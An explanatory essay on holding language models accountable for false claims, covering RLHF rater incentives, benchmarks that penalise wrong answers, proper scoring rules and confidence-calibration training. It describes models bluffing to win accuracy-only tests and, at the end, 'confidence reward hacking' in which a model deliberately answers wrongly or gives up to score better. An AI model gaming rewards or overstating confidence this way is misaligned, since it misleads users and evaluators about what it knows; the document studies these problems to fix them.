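# Making AI claims accountable: accuracy records, penalties for confident errors, checkable sources and developer liability

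## What a human speaker risks by being wrong, and what a model in training does not

Accountability for AI claims concerns who notices when a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, states something false, who bears the consequences, and whether those consequences make later answers more accurate. Developers train a model partly on human judgements of its answers, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater, who is paid to judge or compare answers, rewards an answer by approving of it, and the reward usually stands even if the answer later proves false. Proposals for attaching consequences to such errors include tests that deduct points for wrong answers, public records of accuracy, sources that a reader can check, and legal liability for developers.

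Each proposal imitates part of how people already hold each other accountable. Someone who confidently states falsehoods risks losing others' trust, and listeners rely on that risk when they decide whom to believe.

### Vigilant listeners

Much of what people know comes from what others tell them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) asked how listeners avoid being harmed by this reliance. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect on the listener, and a narrowly self-interested speaker would choose whichever message produced it, true or not. If enough speakers did so, listening would do more harm than good. Since people go on talking and listening, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough to benefit on average. They call the mental habits that make this possible epistemic vigilance,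 and compare them to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone watches everyone else.

Listeners can be vigilant about both what is said and who says it. Checking the content takes little extra effort, because understanding a remark already requires recalling related beliefs, and the listener tends to notice when these conflict. Someone who believes Gil is a doctor and then hears from Lucy that he is 22 will notice the problem, since medical training takes years, and must either give up the belief about Gil or trust Lucy less. Checking the source means asking whether the speaker knows the topic and means well by this particular audience. Joan may be a reliable guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Sperber and colleagues review experiments in which children as young as three already prefer informants who have been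 right before.

Listeners' checking gives speakers a reason to tell the truth. A person who misleads the same neighbours or colleagues whenever it is convenient may gain at first but lose more later, when others hear about it. Sperber and colleagues hold that most communication is honest at least partly because vigilance reduces the number of situations in which dishonesty benefits the speaker. Michaelian (2013) gives vigilance only a minor role and mainly credits the prevalence of honest speakers.

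### Commitment, and what it takes to enforce it

A listener often has only the speaker's word to go on. If a woman says there is a seashell in her pocket without showing it, her companion's reason for believing her is that she said so. Sperber and colleagues argue that in asserting it, she commits herself to supplying genuine information. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) defines a committed speaker as one who is willing to accept a loss, direct or reputational, if the message proves unreliable. The paper adds that the more confidently speakers express a claim, the more they commit themselves.

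Speakers can vary how firmly they commit to a claim. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) observe in *Speaker trustworthiness* that "the key must be in the closet" commits the speaker to more than "the key might be in the closet". Putting "I guess" in front of a claim avoids most of the responsibility for it, and a speaker who only insinuates something can later deny having meant it. Pozzi and Mazzarella describe commitment as an "invitation to trust" that puts the speaker's track record at risk. Following Vullioud and colleagues, they argue that this risk benefits both speaker and listener. Speakers with strong evidence can risk sounding sure and are believed for it, while those with weak evidence have a reason to hold back, which spares listeners some errors. On this account, confidence is informative because speakers risk losing trust when it is misplaced. In the experiments of Vullioud and colleagues,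 participants did withdraw trust from confident advisers whose advice had misled them.

People other than the listener can penalize a speaker for being wrong. Jarczewski (2025), in *Wiser Together*, defines epistemic reputation as a person's or institution's standing in a community, based on how its members perceive them as a source of knowledge. Listeners rarely meet a completely anonymous speaker. A layperson with a question about Catalan Romanesque reliquaries cannot judge the answer, and can hardly judge the expert, Thomas, either, but may know that he has a doctorate in art history and that his earlier answers proved correct. Reputation lets listeners share the work of tracking such a record.

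Reputation penalises a false claim only if four conditions hold: someone finds the error, someone traces it to the speaker, the speaker is still around under the same name with an audience to lose, and the speaker loses trust, customers or employment as a result. All four hold when a surveyor wrongly assures a house buyer that the roof is sound. The first heavy rain exposes the mistake, the surveyor's signature is on the report, the surveyor still practises in the town, and the buyer warns the neighbours. If any condition is missing, a speaker has less to fear from being wrong. A prediction may be too vague to be proved wrong, a rumour may be impossible to trace, or a trader may be about to leave town and no longer need the customers there.

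Reputation is often an unreliable check on human speakers. Sperber and colleagues doubt that it works well across whole populations, where people accept many reputations simply because others do, without anyone having checked them. Institutions partly make up for this. Professional bodies certify doctors and accountants and penalise false claims to a certificate, and scientific journals send papers to reviewers before publishing them.

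### One false answer on its way through training

Feedback training starts with a model that has learned to continue text and, from examples, to respond in a question-and-answer format. The developer then collects human comparisons of answers, trains a second model to predict those comparisons, and adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on the second model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This method follows Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who hired 40 contractors at OpenAI to produce the example answers and comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

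Suppose a prompt asks when the Menai Suspension Bridge in Wales opened. The correct answer is 1826. In the InstructGPT work, most prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's earlier models, but contractors judged the answers, so the person who judged an answer was usually not the person who wanted it. A customer who printed the wrong date on a museum label might have learned of the mistake from the first well-informed visitor. People find many errors this way, by acting on a claim and seeing it fail, but a contractor rates the answer and moves on to the next prompt without using it.

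The model now produces two answers. Answer A says that Thomas Telford's bridge opened in 1819, which is the year work on it began, and links to a heritage page that does not exist. Answer B gives Telford's name, puts the opening in the mid-1820s and admits to being unsure of the year. The rater sees them side by side with no name on either. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a set-up in which the two answers could come from the same model or from different ones. The developer's logs may well show which version wrote which answer, but the rater cannot trace them or ask how the source has done before, as an enquirer would ask about Thomas. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that chatbot readers are in much the same position, because they cannot check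 the source and must judge an answer by its content and its manner, which training has polished.

Then the rater chooses. The Anthropic team told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But it did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and it found that they often preferred answers with web links that did not work, which are among the easiest falsehoods to expose. So the dead link in answer A may count in its favour. If A wins without anyone finding the error, the procedure has still been followed, because, as Lambert notes, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training on it. A rater who had doubts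 about 1819 and only slightly preferred A then counts the same as one who had no doubts.

More raters would help less than their number suggests. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. People may have no settled opinion about harm, so the figure does not carry over to factual questions such as the date of a bridge, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on who gave it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may drift in the same direction, so that their errors do not cancel out. It presents this as a plausible and testable source of distortion and does not claim to have measured its size.

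The developer next trains the reward model, which learns to predict raters' judgements by giving every answer a score r. The standard formula, as it appears in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. If seven raters in ten choose answers like A over answers like B, the gap between the scores settles near ln(7/3), or 0.85. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so even if every encyclopaedia gave the year as 1826, r(A) would not change unless someone changed the label and trained the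 reward model again.

A model may also be replaced while the approval it earned remains stored in the reward model. Lambert writes that vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches, over six weeks in a typical contract, and that developers want comparisons of answers from the current family of models because answers from unrelated models are less useful for training. By the time anyone discovers the mistake about the bridge, a newer version may have replaced the one that made it. The newer version inherits most of the old one's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and so quite possibly the mistake. But it inherits no track record, and the next rater still sees its answers without a name.

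In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train their reward model and 31,000 for this final stage, which involved no human labels. The reward model applies whatever it learned from the raters' choice of answer A, perhaps that an exact year with a link is better than an honest "mid-1820s", to answers about other bridges that no rater has read. Because it scores each answer as a whole, training can reinforce a wrong year along with the good prose around it.

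### A consequence in the wrong place

When a model errs in training, the update changes its behaviour directly, whereas lost trust only gives a surveyor a reason to behave differently. But the update depends on whether the rater approved of the answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves.

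When raters can see an error, the answers they approve are more likely to be true. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should use only information from that text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from. It probably helps that raters can check these answers against the source on their screen. The comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from raters' choices, because InstructGPT had also learned from example answers written by contractors, but it does show that feedback training does not always favour fluent falsehoods.

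Feedback from raters is only one part of current training. Lambert describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on an automatic check, for instance of the final answer to a mathematics problem. Under this method, a false answer earns no reward, however well it is written. Developers also replace some raters with AI systems, in proportions they do not publish. This does not solve the problem if the AI judge, like a human rater, favors an answer for its exact date and link without checking them. The gap between what human speakers and models risk by being wrong is therefore widest for claims that no program can readily check and that raters lack the time and knowledge to investigate. Many of the questions people ask chatbots involve such claims.

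Kubsch argues that a confident human speaker risks something by being wrong, so listeners can infer a little from the speaker's confidence about the evidence behind the claim. Training a model towards what readers prefer produces the same confident tone without that risk, yet listeners still interpret the tone as they would a person's.

### A cue for the rater or a cost for the model

Between people, reputation serves two purposes. Thomas's good name helps the enquirer decide whom to ask, and the prospect of losing it gives Thomas a reason to be careful. A remedy for models can serve either purpose without the other. It could give the rater a cue, such as the model's past accuracy on dates, a stated confidence of 40% beside "1819", or a link that someone has tested. A cue alters the training only if the rater heeds it and prefers B as a result. A remedy could instead penalise the model directly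 by cutting the reward for answer A, even if every rater liked that answer, but somebody would first have to establish that the year is wrong.

The proposals can be compared by who finds the error, who is penalized for it, how long after the answer the penalty comes, and whether it changes the model. In the plain version of feedback training, only the rater can find the mistake about the bridge. If the rater finds it, answer A loses the comparison and the next update penalizes the model. Otherwise, there is no penalty. Now suppose the released model repeats the date to a customer, who looks it up and clicks the thumbs-down button. This feedback comes later than a rater's would, but still quite soon after the answer. The developer decides whether the click changes anything since, according to Lambert, some applications use such feedback to train future models and others only to compare models.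 The customer may also cancel the subscription, in which case the company loses revenue, but the model goes on giving 1819 until someone there decides to retrain it.

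## The case for tests that penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know"

A test comes with an answer key, which the rater of the Menai bridge answers lacked, so whoever marks it can see that 1819 is wrong without doing any research. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Eddie Zhang argue that most tests of language models waste this advantage by scoring a wrong answer the same as an honest "I don't know". Their paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) summarises the argument. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence, and hold that hallucinations persist partly because developers build models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

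The errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so training on other people's birthdays doesn't help with one that the text barely mentions. For facts of this kind, the four researchers prove that a well-calibrated model will, after this stage, have an error rate at least roughly equal to the fraction of such facts that appear only once in its training text. The model can still keep these errors from reaching a reader by declining to answer.

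### Why guessing wins

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0.

So answering is the better policy whenever p, the chance of being right, is above zero. A model that guesses 10 September for a stranger's birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right. Over a thousand such questions, it scores about 2.7 points and gives about 997 false birthdays, while a model that always says "I don't know" scores zero. Similarly, if a developer uses an automatic check as the training reward and it gives no points for either a false answer or an abstention, training favours guessing.

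The researchers looked at how ten well-known benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, score "I don't know". Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software. The exception was WildBench, where another language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a passable reply that contains a falsehood. Language models do some or all of the marking on four of the ten, including WildBench, so a bluff is occasionally marked correct.

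OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one right answer each. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

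### The price of a wrong answer

Now let a wrong answer cost L points, the error penalty, while a right answer still earns 1 and abstention 0. The expected score for answering becomes p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

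L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.5/0.5, or 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 0.75/0.25, or 3, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 0.9/0.1, or 9. The penalty rises steeply because a model that is right nine times in ten has nine correct answers to offset each wrong one. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0, so the model should do that wherever the expected score is negative.

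| Chance of being right | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

School examiners have long penalised wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, deducts marks for them, and the American SAT used to. On a question with five options, losing a quarter of a point for a mistake gives a blind guess an expected score of zero, since L = 0.25 corresponds to t = 0.2.

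Penalising wrong answers reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. With no penalty, o4-mini scores 24 points per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22. When each wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), they score −51 and −4. Their scores fall to −201 and −56 at L = 3, and to −651 and −212 at L = 9. At all three penalties, either model would have scored higher by declining every question, which earns zero.

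A penalty helps only if the model has a usable estimate of p, the probability that its answer is correct. There is reason to think that many do. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, though less so afterwards. OpenAI also points out that recognising a gap in knowledge can be easier than filling it. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows some has to judge how far to trust what it knows. The model only has to decide whether p is above or below the threshold set by the penalty. Training it to state p itself requires a different kind of reward, a proper scoring rule.

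### Printing the penalty in the question

Researchers had proposed error penalties for language models before. Kalai and his co-authors also recommend stating the penalty in the question, and doing so in the tests that developers already compete on.

A test with an "open rubric" states its scoring. For example, a question might come with an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model does best when it is low and a cautious model does best when it is high, so no imperfect model is best at every penalty. If the penalty is stated, one model can be best at every threshold, by answering whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise saying "I don't know". The researchers call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it without asking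 the model for a percentage, by raising the stated threshold and counting how many wrong and right answers the model replaces with "I don't know".

*Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions for rerunning the experiment, shows how to separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of stating it. The researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the open condition, the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer, L, as 0, 1, 3 or 9. If a model responds to the stated penalty, it should decline more questions as L rises. In the closed condition, the prompt contains only the question. The researchers score the same answers under all four penalties, so any change in score comes from the marking alone. The experiment cost $2,778.56, including the fee for GPT-4.1, which marked the answers.

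The experiment also includes a remedy that needs no retraining. A program gives the model the same question twice and replaces inconsistent answers with "I don't know". This catches guesses that vary, such as the three different wrong dates that OpenAI reports a chatbot gave for Kalai's birthday. It misses mistakes that the model repeats, such as answering 1819 both times.

Under right-or-wrong marking, the consistency check can only lower a model's score, because it turns some answers into abstentions and produces no new right ones. A developer who added it would therefore fall on an accuracy leaderboard. With a wrong-answer penalty of L = 1, the same check raises the score if more than half of the answers it withholds are wrong, and with L = 9 it does so if more than a tenth are.

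The researchers want error penalties in mainstream benchmarks as well as in special hallucination tests, several of which already exist. OpenAI argues that one such test has little influence beside hundreds that reward accuracy alone: "If the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses, models will keep learning to guess." The researchers would prefer SWE-bench to state a confidence target, so that a model would lose less for reporting that it had found no fix that met the target than for submitting a broken one. The argument depends on developers using benchmark results to guide training, because a test does not by itself change a model's parameters.

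### Scores on a test that subtracts points

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs a large benchmark of this kind, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer from memory, without search tools. Each right answer adds a point, each wrong one subtracts a point, and abstentions and partly correct answers score zero. The total is scaled to run from −100 to 100. The prompt discloses only part of this scoring. It states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but doesn't give the size of the penalty.

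In November 2025 only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% of the questions right, one of the two highest shares, but answered 81% of the rest wrongly. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but scored higher than GPT-5 because it answered only 26% of the rest wrongly. Jackson and colleagues call the second percentage for each model its hallucination rate.

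Newer models score much higher than these. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' ranking on the earlier question set with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models did about equally well on the published and secret questions, so there is no sign that developers had trained them on the published ones.

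Such a rise could come from knowing more or from guessing less, and we can use the published figures to estimate how much each contributed. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and scored 4.8, so about 31% of its answers were wrong. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and scored 43, so about 24% were wrong. Extra right answers account for about 31 of the 38 points gained. Among the questions each model failed to get right, the share it answered wrongly rose from about half to almost three quarters.

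Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 points with a hallucination rate of 11%, so it must have got about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong. On the same revised test, Claude Fable 5.1 got more right (68%) but also more wrong (about 22%). A high score on an error-penalising test is therefore weak evidence that a model says "I don't know" when it should, and readers who care about this also need the hallucination rate.

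The hallucination rate is just as easy to misread on its own. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, whether those are a tenth of the questions or almost all of them.

### Who sets the penalty?

Which model ranks first can depend on L. The table below shows scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, recalculated from their approximate shares of right and wrong answers in November.

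| Model | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 57 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 56 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

A penalty of half a point per error makes the two practically equal. Jackson and colleagues consider moving to that value because a model that declined every question would have come fourth of the 36 in their first ranking. No real model did this, and the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, but the result invites the complaint that the test's penalty is too harsh. A penalty of 0.5 would reward models for answering whenever they are more than one-third confident, which is sensible in a pub quiz but reckless when the question is about a drug dose.

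Kalai and his co-authors accept that the ideal penalty would match the likely harm of an error, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They argue that the exact penalty matters less once the test states it. A test can use several thresholds, even random ones, and still reward the model that adjusts to each. This works well for measuring whether models adjust, but it does not settle how to rank them, since anyone publishing a single headline figure must still decide how much weight to give the results at L = 1 and L = 9. A plain average would let the largest penalty dominate. The table above has a related weakness, because both models answered under one general instruction and either might have declined more often if told that it would lose 9 points for an error.

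High penalties also require a very accurate answer key. If the key were wrong on 2% of questions, a model that knew every answer would average 0.98 at L = 0 but only 0.80 at L = 9, because it would lose nine points for each true answer the key marked wrong. Language models now do much of the work of writing questions and marking answers. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions in the original AA-Omniscience from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this could favour models related to GPT-5. A version of Gemini marked the answers. Evaluators using L = 9 would need to check the key more thoroughly than right-or-wrong marking requires.

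### From the test to an ordinary question

Including the penalty in the question makes a test fair, but it also marks the question as part of a test. A model trained on such open rubrics might learn to hold back when a prompt includes a 9-point penalty for errors, but guess as freely as before when no penalty is mentioned, such as when a customer asks for the Menai bridge's opening date.

Part of the answer is to set the penalty separately for each use of a model. The researchers allow for stating the confidence target in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer or business customer places before every conversation. A hospital could set 90% and a games company 30%, and a model that had learned to follow stated targets would serve both. Where no target is set, the developer has to choose a default. OpenAI's published rules for its models already rank expressing uncertainty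 above giving confident information that may be wrong, but that ranking doesn't include a number for how confident a model should be before it answers.

The AA-Omniscience results are a reason for caution here, because the test gives every model much the same advice, that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. GPT-5 still gave wrong answers to four-fifths of the questions it failed to get right, while in November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon did so on 4% of the questions it failed to get right. Telling a model to hold back is evidently not enough unless its training has prepared it to comply. A test that always gives the advice also cannot measure what happens without it, which is why the closed condition in the SimpleQA experiment is useful. An evaluator could train a model on stated penalties, then remove them and see whether the additional abstentions persist.

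Ordinary answers also differ in form from test answers. Answer B in the earlier example gave the bridge's opening as the mid-1820s, with the caveat that the exact year was uncertain. AA-Omniscience would give it no points, the same as a bare "I don't know", even though it would have told the customer most of what there was to know. The researchers concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude, but argue that it is better than using only right and wrong. Long replies are also hard to classify, because one false sentence may appear among thirty true ones.

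Some evaluators have begun to penalise errors in longer work. On a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a document that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This discourages inventing details that the task does not require. It does less to discourage guessing at a required fact, because a document that omits the fact also gets no credit, so a wrong guess does not lower the score.

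### Whether developers will accept a lower headline score

A developer that trains a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure gives up the lucky guesses that raise accuracy. In OpenAI's own comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini cut errors from 75% to 26% but lost two points of accuracy. If rivals keep guessing, the careful developer falls behind on leaderboards that count only right answers.

Evaluators can change this without the developers' agreement, because they decide how answers are marked. The weights in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a composite score that ranks models across many tasks, give a fair idea of how far this change has gone. In June 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience made up 8% of the index and avoiding hallucinations 4% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November these shares had risen to 10% and 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

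A weight of 5% is enough to discourage some guessing on the questions concerned. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, replacing one abstention per hundred questions with a wrong answer lowers the index by about 0.12 points, while replacing it with a right answer raises the index by about 0.09. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model is more than roughly 58% confident, which corresponds to a penalty for a wrong answer of about 1.4 times the credit for a right one. Other tests still encourage guessing. HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions that makes up another 10% of the index, gives credit only for right answers, so on those questions the same model gains from guessing at any level of confidence.

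Avoiding false answers has not been enough to put a model at the top of the rankings. When xAI released Grok 4.20 in March 2026, it avoided a false answer on 78% of the questions it failed to get right, which was then a record. The Decoder's headline, *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, led instead with its overall index score, which was 48 against 57 for the leaders. Most of that gap presumably reflects weaker performance on other tasks, since hallucination had so little weight in the index, but a developer reading the coverage would not conclude that avoiding false answers gets a model to the top.

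Bad publicity may be a stronger incentive. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy yet recorded on AA-Omniscience, at 57%. It also had a hallucination rate of 86%, meaning that it gave false answers to 86% of the questions it failed to get right, or about 37% of all questions. The Italian news site Money.it led with the 86% figure in an article titled *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* ("The world's most expensive model is also the most hallucination-prone"). The article contrasted it with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and told business customers that they were paying more for a system that needed more checking. A test that measured only accuracy would have shown GPT-5.5's record score but not its hallucination rate.

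## The case for training models to stake their stated confidence

An error penalty makes a model choose between answering and saying "I don't know". A customer who receives an answer still can't tell whether the model was barely confident enough to answer or nearly certain. Training could instead have the model state a probability with every answer, such as "1819, 40% confident", and base the reward on both that number and whether the answer is right. A wrong answer at 90% would then lose more than a wrong answer at 40%, so the number works as a stake, much as a confident tone does for a human speaker.

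### Why an honest number earns the most

The stake has to make honesty the best policy, and not every formula does. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If c is the stated confidence, the score is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. Lower is better, so a trainer uses the negative of the score as a reward. If the answer's real chance of being right is p, then

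expected reward = −p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, and the term before it is zero only when c equals p. A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of −0.24 if its stated confidence is 40%, −0.49 if it is 90% and −0.40 if it is 0%.

The log score is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its average is also highest when c equals p, but it penalizes overconfidence far more heavily than the Brier score. A wrong answer loses 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%, with no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds one point.

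Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. A similar-looking rule can lack this property. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty equal to the absolute difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), without squaring it. Under that rule, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.48 if it states 60% confidence but only 0.40 if it states 100%, so the rule rewards overstating confidence.

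### A bet at every threshold

The Brier score can be built from the error penalties of the previous section. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out the general connection in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. In this construction, the model faces the same question as a series of bets, one for every threshold t between 0 and 1. In each bet, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. By stating confidence c, the model accepts every bet with a threshold below c and declines the rest.

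Now give the bet at threshold t a weight of w(t) = 2(1 − t) and add up the bets that the model accepted. The totals are

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

The reward is one point for a right answer or zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. An answer given with 90% confidence gains 0.99 if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong, while one given with 40% confidence gains 0.64 or loses 0.16.

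The weights keep the largest penalties from dominating the score. If every threshold had equal weight, a right answer would score c and a wrong one c + ln(1 − c), so a mistake at 99% confidence would lose 3.6 points. With w(t) = 2(1 − t), the bets with the largest penalties count least, and the total loss stays below one point.

A model that states a probability also doesn't have to adjust its answers to a penalty printed in the prompt, which is harder to teach than it sounds. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training a model on maths problems with an error penalty drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and printed in the prompt. That model's share of "I don't know" answers rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. Training with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five,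 worked slightly better than varying it. When a model states a probability, anyone can work out at which penalties answering would be worth the risk, so each user can apply a different threshold to the same model's answers.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with this reward, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score. They prove that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. They also prove that when confidence is stated this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

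The second property needed a proof because a model can also get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. The point for a correct answer removes that incentive. If the model accurately states the probability p that its answer is correct, its expected reward is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct therefore earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and an absurd one earns 0. The proof extends to other proper scoring rules with limited losses, but not to the log score, whose losses can outweigh any fixed bonus.

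In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs of supplied text, and the researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions. The model had to reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state its confidence as a number, and a program checked whether the answer matched the key exactly. For comparison, they trained the same model in the ordinary way, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and asked for its confidence only afterwards. They repeated the comparison with 15,000 maths problems.

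The table gives accuracy and calibration error for each pair of models. To compute calibration error, the team sorted answers into ten bands of stated confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band. An error of 0.37 means stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, with stake | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, with stake |
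|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Adding the stake barely reduced accuracy and made the model's stated confidence much more accurate. With ordinary training, the model was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA and its confidence was off by 37 points, as one would expect from a model that claims near-certainty every time. On the other sets, it was right 54% of the time and its confidence was off by 46 points. Ordinary training also made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse than in the untrained model, whose confidence there was off by 40 points.

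Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the staked model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. They also tried leaving the reward unchanged and training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, which is nearly as good, but this approach requires running two large models, and the model that writes the answers learns nothing from its confident errors. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the single model and the staked model's reward, and also uses the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning.

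### When a wrong answer pays better than an honest attempt

Tan and colleagues show that a model can score higher by giving up than by trying if the stake is too large relative to the point for a right answer. If a trainer doubles the Brier term, a right answer scores 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c². A model that has a 30% chance of being right and states that chance honestly then loses 0.12 points on average. It can avoid the loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Under this reward, which they call Brier-2, giving up scores higher than trying whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. If the trainer instead adds the full log score to the point for a right answer, a reward they call Log-1, the break-even chance is about 65%. They call it confidence reward hacking when a model learns to answer wrongly, or to give up, because this makes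 its confidence easier to get right.

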